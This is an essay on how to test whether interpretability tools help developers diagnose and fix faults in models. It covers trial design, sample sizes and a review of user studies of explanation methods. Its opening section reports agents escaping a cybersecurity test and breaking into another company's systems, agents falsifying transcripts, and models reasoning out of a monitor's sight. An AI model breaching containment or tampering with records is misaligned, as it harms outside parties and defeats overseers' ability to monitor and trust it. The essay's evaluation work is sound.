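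A company that adopts a tool is spending its own money, and it may have seen results that it hasn't published. Since its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic has reorganised its interpretability research around practical safety work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to fully understand how neural networks work, but now favours research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

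Lindsey's reasoning is partly that developers can no longer count on models to write down what they are thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that turn activations into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though Lindsey adds that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

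Anthropic knows more about these monitors than outsiders do, and running them takes computing power and engineers' time, so its decision to use them is some evidence that they catch problems. But much of the argument for the new priorities is that developers badly need such tools, and a pressing need can justify using an unreliable monitor, especially as a backup. The uplift from a white-box monitor would be the number of real problems it catches that existing monitors miss, at the same rate of false alarms. A company could measure this by running both kinds of monitor on the same traffic.

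It is harder to draw conclusions from OpenAI's dealings with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches.

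In November, OpenAI chose Goodfire, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, as outside assessors of its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

All this deserves some weight. OpenAI employs many capable researchers, has full access to its own models, and had an urgent reason to find out what had gone wrong. Its leaders presumably wouldn't have considered spending billions of dollars on Goodfire if they thought the company's methods were worthless.

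But they could have been paying for what the methods might become. If OpenAI saw a 5% chance that Goodfire's technology would eventually be worth $100 billion to it, $5 billion would be a fair price even if the technology were useless today. OpenAI may also have wanted particular people. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

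Letting assessors in can also reassure governments and customers, whether or not Goodfire finds anything with its tools. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but notes that OpenAI presents it as meeting commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord. Altman had publicly promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The programme also has Goodfire assessing OpenAI's models, which is different from OpenAI's developers choosing to build models with Goodfire's tools.

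The investigation of the July incident shows that a company's interest in interpretability may tell us little about its use of interpretability tools. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. OpenAI's 51-page report didn't contain them either.

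This doesn't show that the tools are unhelpful, because white-box analysis may have been impossible by then. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. But OpenAI did say that a black-box method, its current system for monitoring written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. This scenario is also hypothetical, but it is much better than most because OpenAI can test it by running the monitor on the saved transcripts. If OpenAI is right, a white-box monitor would have added little in this case beyond an even earlier warning. It might add more when agents tamper with the record, and METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

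Adoption would be more persuasive if developers were free to ignore a tool and still used it a year later, and if the company paid for it out of its budget for training runs. Even then, expert praise, citations and purchases would not be independent evidence. Researchers pay attention to what leading companies use, and companies take advice from researchers, so the same early enthusiasm can show up in all three. A company that has already decided to introduce a tool could learn more by first giving it to a randomly chosen half of its development teams and comparing their results with those of the teams still waiting.

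## What would a fair test against unaided practice look like?

A company that gives an interpretability tool to a randomly chosen half of its development teams still has to decide which faults count, what the other teams may use, who judges the results and how many faults the test needs. A bad choice on any of these can make a useless tool look helpful or hide the benefit of a good one.

### Defining the effect

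The average uplift $U$ describes only the $n$ problems in one trial. Developers care about problems they haven't met yet, so a trial should aim to estimate the average over a stated population of problems:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\left[\,Y_i(\text{tool}, b) - Y_i(\text{unaided}, b)\,\right]$$

Here $P$ is the population, $i$ is a random problem from it, $Y_i$ is the outcome as before, and $b$ is the budget of staff time and computing. The budget is the same in both terms, and setting up the tool counts against it.

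The population of problems needs a definition that an outsider could apply. "Every behaviour that our automated tests flagged this year and nobody explained within a day" is specific enough, while "faults in language models" is too vague. A log of diagnosis attempts would supply the list to sample from. If toolmakers pick the problems by hand, they will measure the tool's effect on problems that suit it.

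A trial's result can depend on which faults it includes. A tool might solve one in five of the faults that have resisted a month of work but make no difference to ordinary ones. Two careful trials could then correctly report different results, with a large effect in the one that tested stubborn faults and no effect in the one that tested ordinary faults.

### Random assignment

If developers choose when to use a tool, they will probably use it when they are stuck, which means on the hardest faults. A simple comparison of success rates then makes the tool look harmful. Assigning the tool by coin flip removes this bias.

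*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind that METR ran on AI coding tools. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers defined the tasks before the flip, AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Earlier trials had counted lines of code or the number of code changes, and AI can raise these counts by writing wordier code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

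The main outcome was the proportional change in completion time:

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

Beforehand, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had recorded their own time on each task and still misjudged the overall effect. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers", which it suspected might not hold elsewhere. The same caution should apply when someone who has used an interpretability tool for a week feels that it saved time.

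Developers who were allowed to use AI could choose not to, so the trial measured the effect of access to the tools, which is what a company can provide. An interpretability trial should do the same and analyze every developer in the arm they were randomly assigned to. If the analysts dropped everyone who never opened the tool, they would be comparing the keener developers in one arm with a mix of keen and reluctant developers in the other.

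### Problems, developers or training runs?

METR randomised tasks, so each developer worked under both conditions and differences in skill mostly cancelled out. This design is riskier with interpretability tools, because developers can apply what they learn from the tool to their unaided tasks. A developer who learns from an NLA that stray Portuguese replies came from mismatched training pairs will look for mismatched pairs in later tasks, including those she is supposed to do unaided. This improves her unaided results, so the measured uplift shrinks.

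Randomising by developer or team prevents this, but the trial then needs many more people, because a few brilliant developers in one arm can obscure the tool's effect. If the outcome is the quality of a finished model, the trial should also repeat the training that follows each decision. Two runs on identical data can differ because they started from different random numbers, so without repeated runs researchers may mistake a lucky run for a better fix.

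One compromise is a crossover design, in which each person uses every condition in turn, on different problems. Idowu, Osman and colleagues used one in *Machine Learning Experiment Management Tools*, a study of software that records which data, settings and code produced each model. The study is a rare controlled experiment on tools for model development, though not on interpretability tools. Fifteen software-engineering students trained small prediction models with Neptune, which has a web dashboard; with DVC, which uses typed commands; and with ad hoc methods such as spreadsheets. They then answered ten factual questions, such as which run had the lowest error.

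The students worked in three groups of five. Each group took the conditions in a different order, and each condition was used once with each dataset. Of the answers students attempted, 7% were wrong with Neptune, 29% with DVC and 48% with no tool.

The study's crossover design had two weaknesses. The three orders were rotations of one another, so the no-tool condition always came either first or straight after DVC. If DVC left students tired or confused, that would have lowered only the no-tool scores. Using all six possible orders would have spread such effects evenly. Idowu and colleagues also compared the conditions with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which treats the scores as coming from different people and so loses some of the precision gained by comparing each student with themselves.

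### Blind scoring and preregistration

Graders shouldn't know which arm each diagnosis came from, but a phrase like "feature 4,112 was active" would reveal that the participant had used interpretability tools. All participants could fill in the same short form, giving the suspected cause, ten new prompts that should trigger the fault and ten similar ones that shouldn't. A script can then run the prompts and count how many predictions were right.

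Preregistration means publishing the outcomes, the rules for excluding data and the planned analysis before seeing any results. Without it, a trial of five useless tools with four outcomes each has 20 chances of a false success. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false success is 64%. Idowu and colleagues made three comparisons, so they guarded against this by dividing the usual 5% threshold by three. Students completed 96% of the questions with DVC and 84% without a tool. The p-value for this difference was 0.044, which is significant at the usual threshold but not at the stricter one of 0.0167.

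### What should the other developers get?

The most important comparison is with unaided practice, in which developers work without the interpretability tool. They can still use their usual methods, including prompting the model and asking an AI assistant for help. This comparison tests whether a company does better by adding the tool than by carrying on as before.

Any benefit might still come from having a well-built new aid, whatever its kind, so a second arm should get a black-box method with the same budget. If the white-box tool uses ten GPU-hours, the black-box arm gets ten GPU-hours for running prompts, and its developers put as much effort into making the results readable. For the Portuguese chatbot, the black-box method might be an agent that rewrites each prompt in dozens of ways and reports which changes stop the Portuguese replies.

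A third group could get a dummy tool whose output looks normal but contains no useful information. For an NLA, the dummy could show texts from the activations of unrelated prompts. Developers would still slow down, reread the transcript and feel that they had expert help. If they did as well with the dummy as with the real tool, those side benefits would explain the improvement over unaided practice. The dummy would also keep developers who get a tool from knowing whether it is the real one, unless they notice that the texts are irrelevant.

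Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) used this control in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. They recruited 796 people online, showed them explanations of pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices, and asked which model in each pair would be more accurate. Participants who saw random importance scores should have been right half the time, but they scored 54.8% overall and 60.2% in the version of the task with extra, often empty, data fields.

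Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants with nothing else to go on chose the model with the lower error on the displayed example, which was the right choice for six of the ten examples in that version. Participants with SHAP scores got 69.5% right there, 19.5 points better than a coin flip but only 9.3 points better than participants given dummy explanations made of random numbers. Those who saw explanations from ridge regression, a simple model that many people consider easy to interpret, got 46.7% right, which was worse than the dummy group.

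Such controls were unusual, at least when Mohseni et al. (2018) reviewed the field in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*. Most of the studies in the review used only a "no explanation" baseline. A trial shouldn't use only a dummy either, because random output can mislead people and make a useless tool look good by comparison.

Developers in the last arm get an ideal explanation, which is a short, correct account of the cause written by someone who already knows it. This arm estimates the most that any tool could add by explaining the fault. Suppose developers fix 35% of faults unaided, 45% with the tool and 60% with the ideal explanation. The tool has then added 10 of the 25 percentage points available. If developers also fixed 35% with the ideal explanation, a better explanation wouldn't help, and the company should look for the obstacle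 elsewhere, perhaps in how developers turn a diagnosis into a fix. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) recommended something similar in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, calling explanations written by people an important baseline.

### The elicitation confounder

The black-box arm guards against crediting a white-box tool with information that prompting the model would also have revealed. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. The error is particularly easy to make with language models because they can answer questions about themselves. Suppose a developer with an NLA discovers that the chatbot takes its user for a native Portuguese speaker, and a developer without one doesn't. The chatbot might have said so to anyone who asked about the user's native language, in which case the discovery didn't require the NLA.

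They also prove a limit on what the tool can add. Suppose an investigator has to predict a model's yes-or-no answer $Y$ to a new input $X$. She has a transcript $D$ of earlier inputs and answers, and the model's own explanation $V$ of those answers. The tool gives her a further output $W$. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has $X$, $D$ and $V$, and let $A_W$ be the accuracy of the best one that also has $W$. Then

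$$0 \;\le\; A_W - A_0 \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

The conditional mutual information $I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)$ measures how much, on average, seeing $W$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows $D$, $V$ and $X$. The unit is the nat, and a fair coin flip carries about 0.69 nats.

The lower limit is zero because the best predictor can always ignore the tool. The upper limit takes a few steps:

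1. If the investigator thinks the answer is "yes" with probability $\eta$, her best guess is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + |\eta - \tfrac{1}{2}|$.
2. Seeing $W$ moves $\eta$ to a new value. Her expected accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of that move.
3. A result called Pinsker's inequality states that moving a probability by $\delta$ takes at least $2\delta^2$ nats of information. Averaging over all the cases and solving for $\delta$ gives the square root.

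To raise the best possible accuracy by 10 points, the tool's output must therefore carry at least $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$ nats about the answer that the transcript and the explanation don't. That is about 3% of the information in a fair coin flip, so the bound permits large gains from small amounts of information. The bound matters most when prompting has already revealed everything relevant in the tool's output, because then the tool adds no information and can't improve the best possible prediction.

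Real developers, however, aren't the best possible predictors. A developer could miss a pattern in the transcript that the tool makes obvious, so the tool might raise her accuracy by 30 points even though the bound is zero. Any such gain comes from making existing information easier to use, as a calculator does, and a good prompt or a short script might do the same with fewer resources. Testing this requires the budget-matched black-box arm.

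The prompt budget also matters, because ten answers may not be enough to identify the model's rule, while a thousand may reveal it without the tool. In their experiments, Zhong and colleagues gave every method the same ten inputs and answers from each model. They also trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to explain them falsely and some to give no explanation, so that they knew how much prompting could reveal.

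### Outcomes, from weak to strong

Diagnostic accuracy is the easiest outcome to measure, provided the correct diagnosis is independently known. It is also the weakest evidence that a tool improves models, because a developer can diagnose a fault correctly and still fix it badly.

Time to a working fix is closer to what companies want. A fix might count as working only if it brings the fault below an agreed rate on prompts that nobody used while developing it. The analysis also has to include people who never finish. In Idowu and colleagues' experiment, students spent an average of 1.33 hours on the tasks without a tool and 1.62 hours with Neptune, but only 6 of the 15 completed every task without a tool, and people who give up early can lower the average time. A trial should record unfinished tasks as unsolved at the deadline.

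A tool can speed up work more than it raises the work's value, because people take on tasks that the tool makes easy. A developer with an SAE, for example, might label hundreds of features in a week without finding anything that affects users. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. People tend to get such estimates wrong, but the gap is still a reason not to treat time saved as a measure of value.

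A stronger trial would also measure the side effects of each fix, by running the same broad set of tests on every repaired model.

The strongest outcome measure is the final model's quality on held-out tests, which nobody consulted while diagnosing the fault or choosing the fix. Gains at earlier stages can disappear before the final model. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI assistants and agents made coding more productive, but software output didn't rise to match. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. Interpretability could run into a similar bottleneck. If a team can retrain its model only once a week, cutting diagnosis from two days to one may not change the model it releases.

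### How many cases are enough?

Suppose developers fix 35% of faults unaided, and a company wants to know whether a tool raises this to 45%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, counting errors in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The standard formula for the number of cases in each arm gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[\,0.35 \times 0.65 + 0.45 \times 0.55\,\right]}{(0.45 - 0.35)^2} \approx 370$$

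The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because the difference is squared, small effects take many cases to detect. A rise from 35% to 40% would need about 1,470 cases per arm.

Few companies have 740 separate faults to test on. If AI agents do the investigating, runs are easy to repeat, but running an agent 16 times on each of 50 models doesn't produce 800 independent cases per arm, because some models have obvious faults that nearly every run finds and others have faults that nearly every run misses.

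Let $\rho$ be the correlation between runs on the same model, and assume that it is 0.5. If each arm has its own 50 models, 16 runs on each are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{50 \times 16}{1 + (16 - 1) \times 0.5} \approx 94$$

independent cases. A single run on each model would have been worth 50, so the other 750 runs add only 44. Even an infinite number of runs would be worth no more than 100. With 94 cases per arm, the chance of detecting the 10-point rise is about 29%. If the analysts treat the runs as 800 independent cases anyway, they make false alarms far more likely, and a tool with no effect will appear to make a significant difference about half the time.

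Using the same 50 models in both arms recovers much of the lost precision, because an easy model then raises the success rate in both arms. The gain depends on how strongly the models' success rates with the tool correlate with their success rates without it.

| Correlation between a model's success rates in the two arms | Independent cases per arm that 800 runs are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 178 |
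| 0.8 | 381 |
| 1 | 1,600 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the 50 models are just enough. Without pairing, the company would need about 200 models in each arm, again with 16 runs on each. The last row assumes that the tool helps equally with every model, so that the only remaining variation is chance differences between runs. That is unlikely, since a tool that reads activations will probably work better on some faults than others. Adding models usually helps more than adding runs per model. At a correlation of 0.8, the same 800 runs spread over 200 models would be equivalent to about 890 cases.

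Zhong and colleagues sensibly calculated their confidence intervals across models. In one of their three training set-ups, they made 90 predictions for each of 240 models, or 21,600 in all. Their baseline without a tool was right 75% of the time, with a reported 90% interval of 2.3 points either side. Treating every prediction as independent would have shrunk the interval to about half a point either side. However, they give a separate interval for each method, and each one includes the large variation in difficulty between models, which affected every method. An interval for the paired difference between two methods would be more informative and probably narrower.

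### Keeping a control group

People may refuse to work without a tool once they like it. METR found this when it began repeating its trial with newer AI tools in August 2025, as *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains. The repeat included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. When they could use AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

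METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also reduced participation. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided, which were probably the ones where AI would have helped most. One developer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR therefore thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but its trial gives only very weak evidence of how much.

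Interpretability tools are less popular than coding assistants, so for now it should be easier to find developers who will work without them. A company that wants a trial should therefore run it before the tool becomes part of everyone's routine.

Giving everyone the same task stops participants from holding back the cases that suit the tool. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. All of them worked with AI, randomly assigned to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. An interpretability trial could similarly give the control group last year's tool, although it would then measure only the improvement since last year. The pilot also suggests that every arm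 should have the same AI assistant, because a difference between assistants could easily outweigh the effect of an interpretability tool.

### The cost, and cheaper substitutes

A trial with 370 cases in each arm is affordable if each case needs only a diagnosis. At two working days per case and METR's original rate of $150 an hour, the developers' time would cost about $1.8 million. If every case also required a full training run like Olmo 3's, at $2.75 million each, computing would add $2 billion, which no company will pay to evaluate a debugging tool. The largest commercial models probably cost far more to train than Olmo 3.

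Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification helps show what a simpler test leaves out. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task or part of it. In human-grounded evaluation, people who may have no expertise do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people and scores explanations by a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features they contain. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this last kind is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of explanation. A developer has little reason to care about shorter explanations without evidence that they help.

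Training costs fall sharply if the trial uses small models. A short run of the kind the Olmo team used to compare datasets costs about $720, so 740 runs would cost roughly $530,000. Alternatively, both arms could start from the same checkpoint of a larger model and repeat only the last stage of training. Either way, the company could then try a few of the winning fixes at full scale. A trial on small models is useful only if the fixes that work best on them also work best on large models.

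Another way to save money is to reuse model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted faults. Once someone has trained one, any number of investigators can try to diagnose it, and the correct answer is already known. However, planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Some tests need no training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) presents CHIVE, an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. Researchers can score an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the model will respond to an edited prompt, and CHIVE produces thousands of such cases. But these explanations cover only which parts of a prompt affect the model's behaviour. Editing prompts could confirm that the chatbot responds to hints that a user speaks Portuguese, but not whether mismatched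 training pairs caused this.

Replacing human developers with AI agents saves the most staff time and also prevents carry-over. A company can give the same fault to two fresh copies of an agent, one with the tool and one without, and neither will remember what the other learned. This comes close to observing both terms of $\tau$ for the same problem. The result applies to that agent, though, and a person might use the same output better or worse. The company could check by giving a few dozen of the same faults to its own developers, again assigning the tool by coin flip.

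## Do practitioners do better work when given interpretability tools?

Several research groups have run experiments in which they give participants a trained model and a question a developer might face, such as which of two models to release, and show explanations to only some of them. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2024. They concern image classifiers or models that make predictions from tabular data, so they tested heat maps and bar charts rather than NLAs or activation oracles.

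### Faster, but barely better than guessing

The most direct test with practitioners is *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered experiment with 119 data scientists, engineers, researchers and others who worked with machine learning. They had practised it for 40 months on average. Each participant received a coding notebook containing a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, such as which feature they would remove and why the model had misclassified a particular person.

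The control group got a model without ready-made explanations. Two groups got static charts, one from SHAP and the other from a generalised additive model (GAM). The last two groups got interactive dashboards, either Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool, which let users filter the data and edit individual cases.

| Arm | People | Minutes on the questions | Reported effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Correct answers |
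|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59% |
| GAM charts | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 41% |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 42% |

People with interpretability tools took about a fifth as long as people without them, but Kaur and colleagues describe the tool users as 17% less accurate, meaning 17 percentage points. The averages and spreads in the paper imply a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 24 points for that gap.

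The four groups with tools averaged 42%, barely above the 40% expected from random guessing, since two of the five options for each question counted as correct. They finished 15 minutes faster than the control group, but guessing would have been faster still and about as accurate, so the time saved doesn't justify the loss of accuracy.

The control group also had some access to explanations. Its notebook included code for ranking the features by importance and for calculating the numbers behind some of the charts, plus a link to a package that explains individual predictions. One of the hints showed a chart that the other groups saw from the start. So the experiment compared people who were given explanations with people who mostly had to produce their own. This is a reasonable version of unaided practice, since a developer without a dashboard can still write a few lines of code. The result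 is therefore evidence against ready-made explanations, but not necessarily against explanations in general.

### Did people settle for a good-enough answer?

Kaur and colleagues explain their result with the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. Because people have limited time and attention, they usually take the first option that seems good enough rather than weighing every option, which Simon called satisficing. On this account, a participant immediately sees a plausible answer in a clear chart and stops looking.

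The researchers wrote some of the wrong answers to catch people doing this. One question showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction for one person, and asked what the model had predicted. The correct answer was a high income, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. One tempting wrong answer was based on a single large negative bar, and another on common sense about income, given that the person had never married.

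Some of the evidence supports this account. As Kaur and colleagues predicted before collecting data, people with static charts spent less time and effort and used fewer hints. Control participants were far more likely to read documentation and write their own code, which probably made them look closely at the results.

But Kaur and colleagues also predicted that the interactive dashboards would slow people down and make them more accurate, and none of their five predictions about the dashboards came true. Dashboard users reported more effort than chart users, yet finished just as quickly and did no better. One called the What-If Tool "extremely burdensome to navigate". The researchers now think these users were overwhelmed and fell back on quick guesses. They may be right, but they are then using bounded rationality to explain poor answers in two arms because the charts were too easy and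 in the other two because the dashboards were too hard, and it would be difficult to find a result that this account couldn't explain.

The types of answers people chose are also inconclusive. About 60% of the answers from people with tools were "plausible" ones, which the researchers took as a sign of satisficing. But three of the five options on each question were in that category, so random clicking would also produce 60%.

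Careless participants could therefore explain much of the pattern, especially if they were spread unevenly between the conditions. Kaur and colleagues advertised on sites such as Reddit, Twitter and Discord, and gave a $25 gift card to everyone who finished, whatever their score. They designed the control condition to be the hardest, and added hints to it because they worried that people would drop out. If impatient participants abandoned the control condition but clicked through the others in four minutes, the control group would have ended up with the more diligent people. The paper doesn't report how many people dropped out of each condition.

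*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), a later study whose team included Kaur, shows that this worry is plausible. The team first recruited through machine-learning forums on Reddit and through LinkedIn, and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In interviews, they found that most of these people knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The team discarded that round and recruited through university newsletters, industry groups and personal networks instead.

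Low stakes may also have mattered. Nothing happened to participants who got the answers wrong, whereas a developer whose release is blocked has reason to look beyond the first chart. Low stakes alone can't explain the gap between the arms, because everyone received the same payment, but they could explain it in combination with the charts. An easy way to finish is more attractive when little depends on the answer, and only some participants had one. This explanation is compatible with bounded rationality, and it would limit where the result applies. Kaur and colleagues accept that paying for accuracy might improve performance, although they think the rewards would have to be large to motivate professionals with full-time jobs.

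There is only weak evidence for another possible explanation, that people didn't know how to use the tools. Kaur and colleagues found that experience with machine learning, interpretability or the specific tool did not predict satisficing. People who had spent more hours with such tools were slightly less likely to choose the answer that merely looked right on the chart.

Naqvi and colleagues gave SHAP charts to 12 experts and 11 novices, who explored data on Titanic passengers and then answered ten questions. The novices got 81% right and the experts 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did much better than the people who used SHAP in the 2024 experiment, who got 42% right. The scores aren't directly comparable because the questions and data were different. These participants also had a SHAP tutorial and a session of more than an hour, with a researcher watching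 them on video. Data scientists seem able to read SHAP charts well enough when they take their time.

I would therefore put more weight on haste than on incomprehension as an explanation.

A follow-up experiment could test this by hiding the answer options from every group for the first ten minutes. If people with charts then caught up with the control group, the charts would not be the problem, and a company could get more from the same tool by making developers write down their reasoning before acting on it.

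### A heat map that gave away the answer

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested saliency maps on two tasks. They trained one image classifier to detect trains and buses, and another on faulty data in which the pictures labelled "train or bus" showed cars, vans and trucks. In the first task, participants saw 32 examples of the two models' predictions, then chose which model was more likely to be right about new images and which one a company should use at a station. In the second task, counterfactual simulation, participants predicted whether the correctly trained model's answer would change when the researchers blurred part of an image.

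One group saw no explanations. The others saw maps from a popular method (SmoothGrad or GradCAM) or ideal maps that the researchers had drawn to point to the right answer. Half of these groups saw maps only with the examples, and the other half also saw them with the test questions.

| Explanation | Choosing a model: maps with examples only | Choosing a model: maps throughout | Predicting the effect of blur: maps with examples only | Predicting the effect of blur: maps throughout |
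|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80% | 49% | 65% | 63% |
| GradCAM | 69% | 67% | 63% | 58% |
| Ideal map | 72% | 76% | 54% | 68% |

Without any explanation, participants got 68% right on the first task and 57% on the second. None of the differences from these baselines was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People who saw SmoothGrad maps throughout did 19 points worse at choosing a model, which was the difference closest to significance.

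This is weak evidence that saliency maps don't help, because the study was so small. It had 42 usable participants across seven arms, about six in each. The paper's margins of error match those you would get by treating every answer as independent, although each person gave 15 answers on the first task. Even on that generous assumption, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in first-task accuracy only if a map raised it by about 21 percentage points.

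On the first task, the difference between the two models' ideal maps always indicated the right answer, so anyone who understood the code would have scored 100%. People who saw these maps throughout scored 76%. They seem to have had to work out the code from the examples, and they reached very different conclusions. One decided that the model that mistook cars for trains tended to use "things that have smooth lines". A developer can therefore miss information in a heat map, because the map shows where to look but not what it means. A plain sentence such as "model A detects cars" might have worked much better, but nobody in the experiment received one.

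Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe the models in their own words. Of the 12 people who saw ideal maps, 5 noticed that one model mistook cars and other vehicles for trains or buses, compared with 1 of the 6 who saw no maps. The people who saw ideal maps understood the fault better, but they weren't significantly better at choosing a model.

On the blurring task, the real maps seem to have distracted people. When the model detected no train or bus in the original image, blurring the image didn't change its answer. Five of the 6 people without maps mentioned this simple pattern, but only 3 of the 24 with SmoothGrad or GradCAM maps did. That gap is hard to attribute to chance, even with so few people. But the people who spotted the pattern got only 57% of their predictions right, so better descriptions didn't lead to clearly better decisions in either task.

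### Looking for faults that nobody has mentioned

Developers often don't know what kind of fault they are looking for, or whether there is one. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw a model's predictions with saliency maps and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

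Participants firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels and a model whose top layer had been reset to random values, but mainly because the predictions were visibly wrong, which they could have seen without the maps. They were less sure about a model that had learned to rely on the background of the photos. Its median ratings were 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some recommended the model anyway. Every participant saw maps, so the study doesn't measure how much the maps helped.

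Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a control group that saw only predictions. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray when most of that hospital's patients have the disease. The researchers warned only some of the 200 participants about such patterns. Participants who were given explanations saw one of three kinds: SmoothGrad maps; TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-supplied concept; or a list of the most influential training examples.

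Among people who had received no warning, those who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4, and those who saw any of the three explanations gave it a median of 3. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods were ineffective, because no group conclusively rejected the faulty model. The result looks a little better as a measure of uplift, because all three explanations moved ratings in the right direction, and the paper marks the results as statistically significant. But the list of training examples also lowered the median rating of a sound model from 4 to 3, so it may just have made people more suspicious. SmoothGrad and TCAV left the sound model's median at 4. Still, a median of 3 means the typical participant was undecided about the faulty model, and an undecided tester might well let it through.

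TCAV worked best when people knew what to look for. Participants who had been warned and used TCAV rated the faulty model 2, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions. This makes sense, because TCAV can test for a hospital tag only if somebody thinks to look for one. Developers still need another way to work out what to test for.

These results may not apply to professional developers. Only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject.

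Post hoc explanations may contain more evidence of unknown faults than people in these studies used. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in its subtitle that some of them "may be effective" for detecting such faults. It evaluates explanation methods by comparing their output on models with and without a spurious correlation. This is a useful test of whether the explanations contain the evidence, but a developer who doesn't suspect a fault usually has no clean model for comparison.

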